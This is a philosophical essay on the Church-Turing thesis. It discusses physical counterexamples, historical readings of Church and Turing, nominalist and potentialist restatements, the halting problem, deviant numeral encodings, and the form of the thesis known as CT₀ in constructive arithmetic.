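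Copeland and Shagrir disagree about whether randomness also threatens the modest thesis. Copeland argues that a digital computer connected to an unlimited random source would be a counterexample. Shagrir denies that such a computer computes the sequence it generates. Shagrir's view seems more natural if computing a function means obtaining values that its definition has already fixed.

Uncomputable behaviour can also arise without randomness, at least in mathematics. In 1981, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that the three-dimensional wave equation can produce uncomputable results from computable starting conditions. This is a potential counterexample to the bold thesis, but Pitowsky doubted that it was a real one, because the starting conditions are too complicated to be likely in nature and physicists never measure anything to more than a few decimal places.

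The results about spectral gaps concern the super-bold thesis. A material's spectral gap is the difference between the lowest energy it can have and the next lowest. A material is "gapped" if there is a definite next level and "gapless" if the possible energies continue upwards without a break. In 2015, Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can decide whether a material is gapped or gapless from a description of how its particles interact. They encoded the halting problem in descriptions of model materials, so an algorithm that could always detect a gap would solve the halting problem. Cubitt and others later found that phase diagrams, which show how a material's state depends on conditions, can be uncomputable even where those conditions have computable values.

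None of this has to conflict with the bold thesis, since a Turing machine may still be able to simulate each material as accurately as we like. The 2015 proof uses infinite lattices of atoms, but it also has consequences for finite ones. As a lattice grows, it can appear gapless up to some enormous size and then become gapped, and no algorithm can calculate in general the size at which this happens. Cubitt and his colleagues acknowledge that their model is highly artificial and that nobody yet knows whether the result extends to more natural ones.

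A universal Turing machine built from physical parts would be a simpler counterexample to the super-bold thesis, because no Turing machine can determine, for every program, whether the universal machine will halt. But it would need unlimited memory. Cristopher Moore showed in 1990 how to avoid a long tape, in theory, by encoding the tape's contents in the position of a particle that bounces between mirrors inside a square. This requires extreme precision. Predicting the particle's position to within half the width of the square after 100 bounces would require measuring its starting position to within about 4 × 10⁻³¹ of that width. For a square one metre wide, that distance is far smaller than an atomic nucleus.

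Copeland and Shagrir point out that the super-bold thesis can be true only if the universe cannot supply unlimited memory. If the thesis is true, then, nobody could ever build Turing's universal machine in full, because the machine needs unlimited memory.

### The dispute over what Church and Turing meant

Copeland and Shagrir hold that the 1936 thesis concerns only what people can calculate, and Shagrir describes this as the dominant view. They can cite Turing's comparison of his machines to a person calculating, and Church's review of Turing's paper, which describes a human calculator with pencil, paper and explicit instructions as a kind of Turing machine.

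Müller believes that some readers restrict the thesis to people because they want to make room for hypercomputers. If machines could compute more than Turing machines, a thesis about machines would be false, and he suspects that the main reason for the restriction is to avoid attributing that error to Church and Turing. He points out that calculating machines had existed for centuries by 1936, and that Turing's paper calls a number computable "if its decimal can be written down by a machine". In a 1947 lecture, Turing also said that "rule of thumb" processes and "machine processes" were the same thing.

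This evidence is weaker than it looks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turing explained in the same lecture that by a "machine process" he meant one that the type of machine in his 1936 paper could carry out. He was therefore equating rule-of-thumb processes with those a Turing machine can carry out, which amounts to the Church-Turing thesis and its converse. Müller's explanation also fits Gandy badly. Gandy distinguished Thesis M from Turing's claim while trying to prove that mechanical devices cannot go beyond Turing machines, so he had no need to allow for hypercomputers. He later wrote that Turing had not claimed that his limits apply to mechanical devices.

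Müller finds it odd that a decision problem could be unsolvable for people but not for machines. Church and Turing addressed the problem of finding a general method that a person could carry out to decide which formulas of first-order logic are provable. A machine that gave the right answers by other means would not be such a method.

Some evidence supports a more physical reading. Church's review described Turing's machines as occupying a finite space and having working parts of finite size, although Turing's paper did not require either. But no surviving text shows whether Church or Turing would have accepted the bold thesis.

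The two sides disagree less than they appear to. The thesis that Müller defends covers only digital machines that follow algorithms. He accepts that analogue mechanisms may be able to compute functions that Turing machines cannot, and he calls the claim about all machines a "straw man". Even if the thesis applies to machines that carry out effective methods, a relativistic computer would not refute it, because the computer's answer may depend on infinitely many steps.

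### Real computers in a finite universe

Unlike hypercomputers, ordinary computers can do less than Turing machines. Müller calls the computer on his desk universal except for its limited memory. This limit matters because a device with fixed memory, like a machine with a fixed length of tape, cannot even add one to every number. Deutsch also had to treat memory as "in effect unlimited" when he compared real machines with Turing's.

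Kieu (2004), in *Finiteness of the universe and computation beyond Turing computability*, argues that a finite universe would not support the Church-Turing thesis, even though it seems to leave no room for hypercomputers. No device in a finite universe could have the unlimited memory needed to write out all the digits of an uncomputable number, but the same is true of π, which is computable by Turing's definition. Running out of resources would force both a Turing machine and a hypercomputer to abandon a long calculation, but it would not make either give a wrong answer.

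A finite universe would make the modest thesis true of actual devices, but only trivially. Each device could give only finitely many answers, and a Turing machine can compute any finite list of answers if the whole list is built into its table. This would hold even if the device solved part of the halting problem by some unknown physical process.

Defenders of hypercomputers have used similar arguments to put Turing machines and their own devices on an equal footing. The philosopher Mark Hogarth warned in 1994 that anyone who dismisses a hypothetical computer because it does not fit into our universe leaves the Turing machine "to the mercy of the cosmologists". Button replies that the two kinds of machine need different things. He distinguishes two claims about a limit m on the matter and energy in a possible universe w:

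∀w ∃m: every possible universe has some limit.

∃m ∀w: a single limit applies to every possible universe.

It could be that any calculation a Turing machine finishes could take place in some possible universe, however much memory it needs, even though a relativistic computer that needs unlimited memory could not work in any of them. A defender of the modest thesis can therefore ignore the size of our own universe without having to accept relativistic computers. Button admits that this defence still needs a natural account of which universes are physically possible. One candidate is all universes with our laws but different starting conditions.

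His reply does not cover every hypercomputer. Kieu maintains that his quantum method also needs only a finite, though sufficiently large, amount of resources for each question, so the objection has to be that the method does not work. For Turing machines, Button's distinction gives a physical meaning to a tape that can always be extended. It is enough that for every length there is a possible universe with a tape that long, and no possible universe has to contain an endless tape.

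## Whether stating the thesis commits anyone to infinite objects

A tape that grows on demand never has infinitely many squares, but the Church-Turing thesis is usually stated in terms of functions. If a function is a set of input-output pairs, even "add one" has infinitely many members. Antonutti Marfori and Horsten, in *Human-Effective Computability*, call functions infinite abstract objects, which people can access only through expressions that denote them. So a nominalist, who denies that abstract objects such as numbers and sets exist, may seem unable to state the thesis.

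### The argument from quantification

A realist can support this conclusion with a criterion that the American philosopher W. V. Quine proposed in 1948. By this criterion, a theory is committed to the existence of whatever its variables range over. With its variable made explicit, the thesis reads:

For every function f, if a person could find the values of f by an effective method, then some Turing machine computes f.

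People who assert the thesis are committed to functions because they believe it has instances, such as addition. Strictly, the thesis alone doesn't commit them, since a sentence that begins "for every function" would be true even if there were no functions, just as logicians count "every unicorn has a horn" as true if there are no unicorns.

Gaifman (2012), in *On Ontology and Realism in Mathematics*, finds Quine's criterion useful for separating theories that quantify only over numbers from those that also quantify over sets of numbers. The usual wording of the thesis quantifies over functions, which belong with the sets, so it assumes more than elementary arithmetic does.

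Gaifman also shows where Quine's criterion fails. The German mathematician David Hilbert rejected completed infinite collections, and the finitist arithmetic associated with him replaces the phrases "every number" and "some number" with formulas that hold for any numeral we put into them. These formulas contain no quantified variables, so by Quine's criterion finitists would not be committed to any numbers. Gaifman thinks it absurd to deny that they are committed to all the natural numbers, at least as a potential infinity. A wording of the thesis may therefore presuppose an unending supply of numerals even if it commits no one to infinite objects by Quine's criterion.

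Realists can also appeal to Gödel, who thought that the concept of a mechanical procedure had always been sharp and that Turing was the first to see it clearly. In *The Anti-Mechanist Argument Based on Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, Quinon (2020) says Gödel believed that we can define computation without referring to any particular domain of objects, and describes this belief as part of his platonism.

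But the concept that Gödel credited Turing with finding is of something finite, a list of instructions that a person follows step by step. Even if that concept exists independently of us, it does not follow that any infinite set does. The agreement between the definitions of Church, Turing and Post is some evidence that the concept is sharp. A nominalist can describe this agreement without mentioning concepts or functions, because one recipe turns any set of Church's equations into a machine table and another does the reverse.

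### A version about rules and tables

The nominalist can reword the thesis as follows:

For any rule that a person could follow, someone could write a machine table that gives the same outputs.

A "rule" here is an effective method, such as the school rule for adding decimal numerals. The thesis implies that someone could write a table for a machine that prints the same numeral as this rule gives, whichever two numerals we start with. The rule, the table and each numeral are finite.

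This is close to how some logicians have stated the thesis. In 1948, Turing wrote that no "rule of thumb" or "purely mechanical" task is beyond his machines. This wording does not refer to functions or numbers. Georg Kreisel defended a stronger claim, which he called "Church's Superthesis". As Antonutti Marfori and Horsten explain, it matches each algorithm with a program that carries out the same process, not just one that produces the same results.

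The rewording works because the thesis concerns only functions that come with a method, so we can mention the method instead of the function. Functions without a method matter only for stating what the thesis excludes. The nominalist can then replace "no effective method computes f" with "no rule always gives the right answer to this question", if the question has a finite wording, such as "Does this program halt?"

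A strict nominalist may still object to the rewording, because a rule that two people can both write down seems to be a pattern of symbols rather than a particular patch of ink. Hilbert tried to base arithmetic on rows of strokes, which look more concrete than numbers. Gaifman replies that an endless sequence of ever longer rows is hardly concrete.

A strict nominalist also has trouble saying that a machine reaches a result. In 1947, Quine and the philosopher Nelson Goodman tried to do without any abstract objects. According to Gaifman, their project ended because they could not define "is an ancestor of" using "is a parent of" and other predicates of concrete individuals. A person's ancestors are usually defined as those who belong to every set that contains the person's parents and the parents of each of its members. The final stage of a machine's run is related to its first stage in the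 same way, with "comes immediately after" in place of "is a parent of". So the usual definition of "the machine eventually halts" also mentions sets.

The nominalist can avoid these sets by appealing to a single inscription. A machine halts if someone could write out a record of its run in which each line follows from the previous one by the machine's table and the last line shows the machine halting. This record has five lines for the machine that adds one stroke to a row of three, but it would not fit into the observable universe for the six-state machine that mxdys found in 2025. The nominalist's "could" therefore has to cover records too long to physically write, which amounts to replacing completed infinite collections with a potential infinity of inscriptions.

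### The halting problem without infinite sets

A nominalist can also use the thesis to show that no effective method solves the halting problem, because the proof that no program solves it needs only finite texts.

Suppose that someone proposes a program D to decide the halting problem. Given the text of any program and an input, D is supposed to print "halts" or "runs forever" and then stop. From D we can write a new program C, which does the following:

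1. It makes a second copy of whatever text we give it.
2. It runs D, using one copy as the program and the other as that program's input.
3. If D prints "halts", C moves right along the tape forever. If D prints "runs forever", C stops.

C consists of D and a few extra lines, so anyone who has D can write C. Now we run C on its own text. In step 2, D has to determine whether this run halts.

| What D prints | What C does next | Result |
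|---|---|---|
| "halts" | moves right forever | D is wrong |
| "runs forever" | stops | D is wrong |
| nothing | never gets past step 2 | D gives no answer |

So D fails on at least one question, namely whether C stops when run on its own text. For example, suppose D imitates the given program for a million steps, then prints "halts" if the program has stopped by then and "runs forever" if it has not. When we run C on its own text, D begins to imitate C. The imitated C cannot stop within a million steps, because it must first complete a million steps of imitation itself. D therefore prints "runs forever", and C stops. Raising D's limit to a billion steps would not help, because we could write a new C from the new D.

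The proof assumes only that a correct D would print one of two answers, and it derives a contradiction from each, so it does not need the assumption that every program either halts or runs forever. If D prints nothing, we might never discover this, but the proof needs only that D has not given the right answer. Someone who rejects both object realism and truth-value realism about arithmetic can therefore accept the proof.

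So far this result is only about programs. We need the thesis to conclude that people cannot solve the halting problem by rule either, and the nominalist's version is enough. By that version, if a person had a rule for the halting problem, someone could write a table that gives the same outputs. We could then use this table as D and write a program C for which the rule gives a wrong answer or none. Logicians call this technique diagonalisation.

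### The counting argument

Cantor's way of comparing infinite collections also shows that there are more functions than programs. We can list all programs by length, with those of equal length in alphabetical order, but no list contains all functions on the natural numbers. Given any list f₁, f₂, f₃, … of such functions, we can define a new one:

g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1

For example, if f₁(n) = n, f₂(n) = 2n and f₃(n) = n², then g(1) = 2, g(2) = 5 and g(3) = 10. The function g differs from f₁ at 1, from f₂ at 2 and so on, so it is not on the list. Since a list can contain every program but not every function, some functions have no program.

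The construction of g poses no problem for a nominalist, but the conclusion that some functions have no program does. Suppose we count only functions that have programs, and that some program could list programs for all of them, with each listed program printing a number for every input. Then "run the nth program on n and add one" would be a program of the same kind, and the function it computes would not be on the list. This shows only that no program can produce such a list. To conclude that some functions have no program, we have to assume a totality of all functions, including those that no rule generates, and compare it with the programs.

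The nominalist has to give up the claim that uncomputable functions vastly outnumber computable ones. This makes little difference to the usual applications of the thesis. Mathematicians usually prove that a problem is unsolvable by showing that a method for solving it would also solve the halting problem, and this does not require counting functions.

### Numerals and deviant codings

The nominalist's version refers only to symbols, which suits Turing machines because they operate on symbols, not numbers. Boker and Dershowitz say that on the dominant view, the thesis is strictly about functions over strings that represent numbers. Shapiro (2017), in *Computing with numbers and other non-syntactic things*, holds that it makes sense to compute directly only with things like strings, and that computing with numbers always requires a notation.

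The function a machine computes therefore depends on how we read its symbols. Suppose a machine doubles a row of strokes, turning three strokes into six. If n strokes stand for n, it has turned 3 into 6. If n + 1 strokes stand for n, as in some textbooks, it has turned 2 into 5. Other textbooks use n + 1 strokes for an input and n strokes for an output, in which case it has turned 2 into 6.

These differences are harmless, because the same functions are computable in all three notations. But some notations seem to make an uncomputable function computable. We could label the programs on our list with numbers, giving the even numbers in order to those that halt on a blank tape and the odd numbers in order to those that do not. The labels might begin like this:

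| Program | Does it halt? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| P₁ | yes | 2 |
| P₂ | no | 1 |
| P₃ | no | 3 |
| P₄ | yes | 4 |
| P₅ | yes | 6 |

*Nowhere to Hide*, a set of notes on computational models, describes a labelling of programs in which the even labels go to the programs that do not halt, so a machine can find out whether a program halts by reading the last digit of its label. *Deviant Encodings* (Copeland and Proudfoot 2003) describes several related tricks, some of which depend on how we represent the input and others on how we represent the output.

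The trick doesn't let us solve the halting problem, because we can't label a new program without first finding out whether it halts. It doesn't contradict the proof either, because the program D in the proof works on program texts, and no program can turn every text into its label.

Rejecting infinite objects does not by itself rule out these labels, even though the complete list of them is infinite. One short sentence describes them all: the nth program that halts gets the label 2n, and the nth program that does not halt gets 2n − 1. A nominalist who accepts truth-value realism about arithmetic can understand this sentence as well as a platonist can. Anyone who objects to the labels must therefore argue that nobody could assign them by following a rule.

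### Rescorla's circularity argument

Rescorla (2007), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, accepts the thesis but argues that this objection makes Turing's account circular. He imagines a person who uses a deviant notation while obeying all of Turing's restrictions, such as seeing only a few squares at a time and having finitely many states of mind. The restrictions limit what she does with the symbols but not what they stand for, so they do not prevent her from computing a function that is uncomputable in ordinary notation.

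The obvious remedy is to require that a person could work out by rule which number each symbol stands for. This excludes the deviant notation, but it amounts to requiring a computable notation. We would then be explaining "computable function of numbers" in terms of computing a number from a symbol.

Rescorla thinks the thesis survives. If a person can compute a function of numbers and can read and write ordinary numerals by rule, she can start with a numeral, work out which number it stands for, compute the function and write down the result. This process turns strings into strings, so by Turing's argument a machine could do the same. Rescorla objects that Turing did not explain what it is to compute a function of numbers, although Gandy and Sieg credit Turing with such an analysis.

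We could avoid the circle by choosing one notation, such as rows of strokes, as a textbook by George Boolos and Richard Jeffrey does. This gives the right class of functions, but Rescorla objects that the choice is arbitrary, since the Babylonians calculated in base 60 and a general account should cover them too. Requiring a function to be computable in every notation would be too strict, because Shapiro proved that the only such functions are those that, apart from finitely many inputs, either always give the same value or return the input unchanged.

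In 1982, Shapiro proposed accepting a notation if a machine can always turn the numeral for one number into the numeral for the next. Bazhenov and Kalociński explain in *Relatively acceptable notation* (2022) that all recursive functions are then computable in the notation. The test also excludes the deviant labels. If a machine could turn each program's label into the label of the next program on the list, it could start with the label of P₁ and reach the label of any program. Its label's last digit would then show whether that program halts, which no machine can determine for every program. Shapiro's test avoids the circle because it requires only that a machine turn some strings into others.

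Requiring only that a machine can compare numerals would be too weak a test. Bazhenov and Kalociński point out that a machine may be able to compute which of two numerals stands for the larger number without being able to compute the next numeral, contrary to what Benacerraf suggested. For example, take symbols a₁, a₂, a₃, … in that order, and whenever the nth program halts, add a symbol between aₙ and aₙ₊₁ that records how many steps the program took. A machine can check whether such a symbol belongs to the notation by running the program for that many steps, and it can compare any two symbols. But the symbol after aₙ is aₙ₊₁ only if the nth program never halts, so a machine that could always find the next symbol would solve the halting problem.

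Rescorla replies that Shapiro's test also fails if several numerals may stand for the same number. For example, a notation could consist of infinitely many rows of numerals, each counting upwards from a different member of an uncomputable set of numbers. To add one, a machine only has to move one place along a row, but nobody can compute where every row starts. We can repair the test by also requiring that a machine can tell whether two numerals stand for the same number, and *Nowhere to Hide* makes a similar assumption. Rescorla accepts that the repaired test picks out the right notations, but he thinks we trust it only because it guarantees that people can read the numerals, the requirement that led to the circle.

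Quinon concludes that analysing our existing concepts offers no fully satisfactory way out of such circles. She prefers to treat the thesis as an explication, which replaces a vague everyday concept with an exact one. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025) proposes accepting an encoding if a Turing machine can derive it from an "inherent" description of the objects in first-order logic. But deciding which descriptions are inherent seems no easier than choosing a notation.

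Rescorla's argument is a problem mainly for people who want a thesis about numbers. He concedes that Turing may well have explained what it is to compute with strings, which is all the nominalist's version of the thesis requires. He also allows that giving up computation with numbers might be fairly plausible for someone who already rejects ordinary mathematical talk about them. He thinks everyone else would have to give up too much, because we normally say that the multiplication method taught in school computes the product of two numbers. He adds that people who use numerals to do this are still computing with numbers.

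### Olszewski's argument against platonism

In 1999, the philosopher Adam Olszewski tried to use the thesis to refute platonism. His argument relies on an example of a function that is supposed to be effectively computable although no Turing machine computes it. The thesis rules out such a function, so if platonism implied that one existed, platonism would be false.

In *How not to use the Church-Turing thesis against platonism*, the philosopher Rafal Urbaniak objects that Olszewski confuses effective computability with computability by any means. Even if a platonist could somehow perceive whether each program halts, she would be relying on insight rather than following instructions, so she would not be using an effective method. Rescorla makes the same point about an imaginary person who "just knows" the values of an uncomputable function.

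Urbaniak also argues that, even if Olszewski's argument worked, it would count against truth-value realism in general, not platonism in particular. The imaginary platonist can perceive the right answers only if there is a right answer for every program. A nominalist who accepts truth-value realism about arithmetic agrees that there is, without believing that numbers exist. To refute platonism in particular, Olszewski would need a function whose values people could find only if mathematical objects existed.

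## Potential infinity and constructive mathematics

A nominalist can state the Church-Turing thesis without infinite sets, but only by appealing to records that someone could always continue. Linnebo and Shapiro recall that when one of them asked a teacher about the infinite tape of a Turing machine, the teacher replied that the tape need not be infinite as long as one lives near a tape factory and can get more.

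A tape that can always be extended is enough for every run that halts. But "this program never halts" is about every stage of a run that has no last stage, and at each stage the tape is still finite. Strict finitists would object to the assumption that the tape can always be extended. People who accept that assumption still disagree about what could make a statement that a program never halts true.

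### Truth in a growing series of finite domains

In *FM-representability and beyond*, Mostowski and Zdanowski suppose that the world is finite but that we can always enlarge it by finitely many new things, and ask which infinite sets we could still describe. For simplicity, they let the world contain only numbers. Mostowski takes a potentially infinite domain of numbers to be the sequence of sets {0}, {0, 1}, {0, 1, 2} and so on, each of which is finite.

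In arithmetic on a finite domain such as {0, 1, …, 9}, the statement 3 + 4 = 7 is true, but 7 and 5 have no sum. The statement "There is a largest number" is true in every finite domain, although the largest number differs from one domain to another.

As the domain grows, a formula about a particular number may switch between true and false. In Mostowski's definition, a formula φ represents a set R if, for each number a, the formula eventually stops switching and has the right truth value from then on:

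If a ∈ R, then ∃k ∀n ≥ k: φ(a) is true in {0, …, n − 1}.

If a ∉ R, then ∃k ∀n ≥ k: φ(a) is false in {0, …, n − 1}.

The size k may be different for each a. The same definition works for relations between several numbers.

"P halts" abbreviates the formula "there is a number t such that program P has stopped by step t". The table shows the formula's truth value for two programs.

| Largest number in the domain | P stops at step 1,000 | P never stops |
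|---|---|---|
| 10 | false | false |
| 999 | false | false |
| 1,000 | true | false |
| 1,000,000 | true | false |

For the program that stops, the formula is wrong in every domain up to 999 and right in all larger ones. For the program that never stops, it is right in every domain, but we can't tell from any of them that it will stay right, because a program that stops at step 1,000,001 has the same entries in all four rows. Mostowski and Zdanowski use a slightly different formula, which tests whether the domain contains a number that encodes the complete record of a run. That number is far larger than 1,000, so the formula changes from wrong to right at a larger domain, but the pattern is the same.

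The formula therefore represents the set of halting programs in a world that is only potentially infinite, although no Turing machine can decide which programs belong to that set. Mostowski proved that the sets representable in this way are exactly those a Turing machine could decide if it could look up the correct answer to any halting question.

Even this has limits. One example is the set of programs that halt on only finitely many inputs. We can try to represent it with the formula "the largest number does not encode a finished run of P". If P halts on finitely many inputs, the formula is true in every domain that extends beyond the last code of a finished run. If P halts on infinitely many inputs, the formula becomes false each time the domain reaches another code, but it never settles on "false". The set is too complex for any formula to represent. We also cannot always tell whether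 a formula settles for every number. Mostowski and Zdanowski show that this problem is harder than the halting problem.

Mostowski and Zdanowski also consider a slightly looser definition, in which φ(a) may switch between true and false forever, provided that the share of domains in which it is true approaches a limit. That limit must be above one half if a belongs to the set and below one half if it does not. This definition captures exactly the same sets as the original one.

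The idea of an answer that changes and then settles is older than Mostowski's work. In 1965, the philosopher Hilary Putnam loosened the notion of a decision procedure in *Trial and error predicates and the solution to a problem of Mostowski* (the title refers to a different Mostowski, the logician Andrzej). His procedures may change their answer finitely many times. The last answer has to be correct, but nobody needs to be able to tell that it is the last. For the halting problem, such a procedure answers "no" at once, runs the program and changes its answer to "yes" if the program stops. It is not an effective method, because a person who follows it may never be able to report a result.

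### The assumption that we would know

Mostowski (2007), in *Potential Infinity and the Church Thesis*, nevertheless used finite domains to argue for the thesis. He needed a further assumption to exclude sets such as the set of halting programs. Mostowski (2001) described this assumption as very general in *Re: The Church Thesis*, a message to other logicians. Under this assumption, if a set R is decidable in the intuitive sense, the question "Is n in R?" must be meaningful for each n, and nobody could solve such a question without our knowing it.

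A simple version of the argument shows how this leads back to the computable sets. Suppose that when the truth value of φ(a) has settled, some finite domain contains a sign that it has, and that a second formula expresses this sign. A Turing machine can then go through the domains in order, checking both formulas in each by trying every case, since each domain is finite. When the sign appears, the machine reports whether φ(a) is true. If a sign eventually appears for every number, the machine decides the set. The set of halting programs does not meet this condition, because no sign in a finite domain could reliably show, for every program that never halts, that it never will.

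The logician Michał Tomasz Godziszewski doubted that such an argument can work. According to ILLC's *31 March 2015, Logic Tea, Michal Tomasz Godziszewski* (2015), a talk notice from Amsterdam's Institute for Logic, Language and Computation, he held that some of Mostowski's assumptions already contain the thesis. The simple version has this weakness because it assumes that any sign a person could recognise by rule can be expressed by a formula and checked by a machine, which is close to what the argument is supposed to prove.

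Godziszewski also considered the thesis that the sets we can learn in the intuitive sense, through answers that eventually settle, are the ones an algorithm can learn this way. He described an interpretation of "computable" on which this thesis is true but people can compute more than Turing machines can. So even if we knew which answers eventually settle, we could not infer which of them we can reach by an effective method.

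In an abstract of the paper, Mostowski (2001, *The Church Thesis*) says that his proof depends essentially on a mathematical model of the world we are in, and that he also considers another model, in which the thesis appears "very far from being true". Turing's argument does not depend on a choice of model, because it starts from what a person can do with a steady supply of paper. The two models are therefore better evidence about Mostowski's proof than about the thesis. His theorem about which sets finite domains can represent does not depend on the assumption that we would know.

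### Linnebo and Shapiro's modal account

Mostowski (2015), in *Potential and actual infinities*, describes potential infinity with two claims, that the world is finite and that it is greater than any given finite amount. He adds that this is inconsistent "when we try to comprehend the situation". The claims conflict if both describe a single world, because a finite world has a definite size and cannot exceed it. Linnebo and Shapiro's definition avoids the conflict by making the second claim about what is possible.

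They apply this to ordinary arithmetic by translating "for every" as "necessarily, for every" and "there is" as "possibly, there is". If Run(P, c) means that c encodes a finished run of P, then "P halts" and "P never halts" become:

◇∃c Run(P, c)

□∀c ¬Run(P, c)

If a program P stops at step 1,000, the first formula is true at every stage, even when the only number is 0, because someone could later generate the code of the run. In Mostowski's domains that are too small to contain that code, "P halts" is false, because "there is" covers only the numbers already present. "There is a largest number" is true in all his domains, but its translation is false, because a larger number is always possible.

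Under three assumptions made by Linnebo and Shapiro, a conclusion follows from some premises in classical first-order logic exactly when the translated conclusion follows from the translated premises. The assumptions are that a number, once generated, never disappears, that generating some numbers never prevents us from generating others, and that basic facts, such as which number comes after which, never change.

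The condition that no choice prevents another is easy to overlook. Someone with just enough flour and eggs for a loaf or a cake could make either but not both. "There is a loaf and there is a cake" would then be true in translation, because each could be made, while "there are at least two things" would be false, because making one rules out the other. Numbers avoid this problem because they don't use up materials, but written numerals use up paper, so a nominalist who replaces numbers with inscriptions has to assume that the paper never runs out.

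Linnebo (2023), in *Mathematics with the potential infinite*, concludes that someone who accepts only potential infinity (a potentialist) may use first-order Peano arithmetic, the standard theory that generalises about numbers but not about sets of numbers. This theory is enough to prove that no program solves the halting problem, because numbers can encode programs and their runs. Linnebo's conclusion does not extend to arithmetic with arbitrary infinite collections. A potentialist cannot even say that some things are all the numbers, because whichever things we pick out, there could be a number that is not among them. A potentialist can still use the predicate "is even", because it applies to new numbers as they appear. Potentialists can therefore accept a function as a rule, though not as a completed set of input-output pairs.

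Critics have doubted that this is a real alternative to actual infinity. The philosopher Karl-Georg Niebergall argued that everything is either finite or infinite, which leaves no room for anything in between, though he granted that one could try to define potential infinity in terms of possibility. The translated theory may also look like ordinary arithmetic in different words if the deductions in one match the deductions in the other. Linnebo and Shapiro reply that the two theories disagree about collections, and that how far their meanings differ depends on how firmly we grasp "possible". They don't settle which kind of possibility is involved. Many philosophers would say it is not the ordinary kind, because they think that numbers either exist necessarily or could not exist at all.

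Explaining what "possible" means can also bring back actual infinity. *The Potential in Frege's Theorem* (2021) defines models in which every world has finitely many objects, but each model contains infinitely many worlds. Using such a model to explain "there could be a larger number" therefore relies on a completed infinite set. Linnebo and Shapiro use possible worlds only as an aid to the imagination and leave "possibly" and "necessarily" undefined. Potential infinity avoids actual infinity only for people willing to do the same.

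### Truths that need a finite stage

Linnebo and Shapiro use the term "liberal potentialism" for the view that statements about what could be generated are true or false in the usual way. On this view, the six-state machine Antihydra either could reach a halting state or could not, even though its run never exists as a whole. Liberal potentialists are therefore realists about the truth values of arithmetical statements without accepting that any infinite object exists.

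Strict potentialists add that each truth must be made true by some finite stage. If Antihydra halts, the stage that completes the record of its run makes this true. If it never halts, it is hard to see which stage could make that true, since no stage includes every step. Linnebo and Shapiro take an answer from the mathematician Hermann Weyl, who wrote in 1921 that a statement about all numbers can be true because it lies "in the essence of number". Similarly, every gold atom has 79 protons because of what gold is, so we don't need to check each atom.

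To make this precise, they use a method that Kleene introduced in 1945. It assigns some statements a "realizer", a number that encodes what makes the statement true. A realizer for "every n has property F" is the number of a Turing machine that takes any n and returns a realizer for "n has property F". A realizer for "A or B" indicates which of the two is true and includes a realizer for it. So a realizer for "every program either halts or never halts" would have to be the number of a machine that determines, for each program, whether it halts. No such machine exists, so this statement has no realizer and does not count as true.

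Classical logic accepts the statement as an instance of excluded middle, the principle that "A or not A" holds for every A. Strict potentialists use intuitionistic logic, which does not assume excluded middle. With this logic, the axioms of Peano arithmetic give Heyting arithmetic, whose theorems all have realizers.

Linnebo and Shapiro say that each truth is made true after finitely many steps, because every realizer is a single number. But whether a number realizes a statement about all n depends on what the machine it encodes does with every input, including whether it always halts. The definition of a realizer for such a statement therefore still involves infinitely many cases.

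### The circularity objection

Constructive mathematicians also use intuitionistic logic, traditionally because they accept a statement only when they have a construction that establishes it. To assert that there is a number with some property, they must be able to find one. To assert "A or B", they must be able to tell which is true. To assert "for every x there is a y", they need a method that turns any x into a suitable y.

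The thesis seems to offer an exact account of such methods, as Turing machines that halt on every input. The functions they compute are the total recursive functions. The Hungarian logician Rózsa Péter and the Dutch mathematician Arend Heyting, after whom the arithmetic is named, objected that this account is circular. A machine e halts on every input if:

∀n ∃t (e has halted on input n by step t)

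If we read "there is a t" classically, a machine might qualify even if nobody can show that its runs end, and a constructive mathematician has no reason to regard such a machine as a method. If we read it constructively, we need a method that finds a suitable t for each n, but "method" is the notion we were trying to explain. Running the machine and counting its steps finds t only if the run ends.

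For example, a machine might search for the first prime number larger than n. Euclid's reasoning gives a limit on how far it has to search. If we multiply the numbers from 1 to n and add 1, no number from 2 to n divides the result, so the result's smallest prime factor is larger than n. If n is 4, the result is 25, so the machine has to find a prime by the time it reaches 25 (it finds 5 immediately). This proof that the search ends is constructive because it gives a limit for every n.

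In other cases we might show only that it is contradictory for the machine to run forever, without finding a limit on the number of steps. Constructive mathematicians disagree about whether this proves that the machine halts. Followers of the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov say that it does, relying on what is called Markov's principle. Heyting and other intuitionists did not accept the principle. So two people can agree on every line of a machine's table and still disagree about whether the machine computes a total function.

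The objection is strong against anyone who wants to define constructive mathematics using Turing machines. It is much weaker against the thesis of 1936, because the definition of an effective method also includes "finitely many steps". Whatever someone accepts as adequate evidence that a person's calculation will end is also adequate evidence that a machine imitating it will halt. In his footnote on "there exists", Church left readers to choose what evidence to accept. The nominalist's version, about rules and tables, can avoid this choice if it requires only that the table give the same output as the rule whenever the rule gives one.

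### The principle called Church's thesis in constructive arithmetic

Some constructive mathematicians add a formal principle to Heyting arithmetic that they also call Church's thesis. Logicians abbreviate it as CT₀. Smith (2007), in *Church's Thesis after 70 Years*, gives this formula in a discussion of work by the philosopher Leon Horsten:

∀x∃y A(x, y) → ∃e∀x∃m∃n [T(e, x, m) ∧ U(m, n) ∧ A(x, n)]

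Here T(e, x, m) means that m encodes a complete run of program e on input x, and U(m, n) means that this run outputs n. The principle is therefore that if for every x there is a y such that A(x, y), then a single program finds such a y for every x. If A(x, y) means "y is a prime larger than x", one such program searches for a prime larger than x.

CT₀ contradicts the claim that every program either halts or does not. To see why, let H(x) mean that program number x halts on input x.

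1. Suppose that for every x, either H(x) or not H(x).
2. Let A(x, y) mean that y is 1 and H(x), or that y is 0 and not H(x). By step 1, every x has such a y, namely 1 in the one case and 0 in the other.
3. By CT₀, some program e takes any x and outputs a y for which A(x, y) holds.
4. This program outputs 1 if program x halts on its own number and 0 if it does not.
5. The proof that no program solves the halting problem rules out e, because it needs only the case of a program run on its own text.

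So CT₀ implies that the supposition in step 1 is false. But that supposition is an instance of excluded middle (which the computer scientist Bruno Marchal calls "arithmetical realism" when it is applied to arithmetic), so classical arithmetic proves it. CT₀ is therefore inconsistent with classical arithmetic, as Linnebo and Shapiro note. It is consistent with Heyting arithmetic, because everything provable in Heyting arithmetic with CT₀ added has a realizer, and no contradiction has one.

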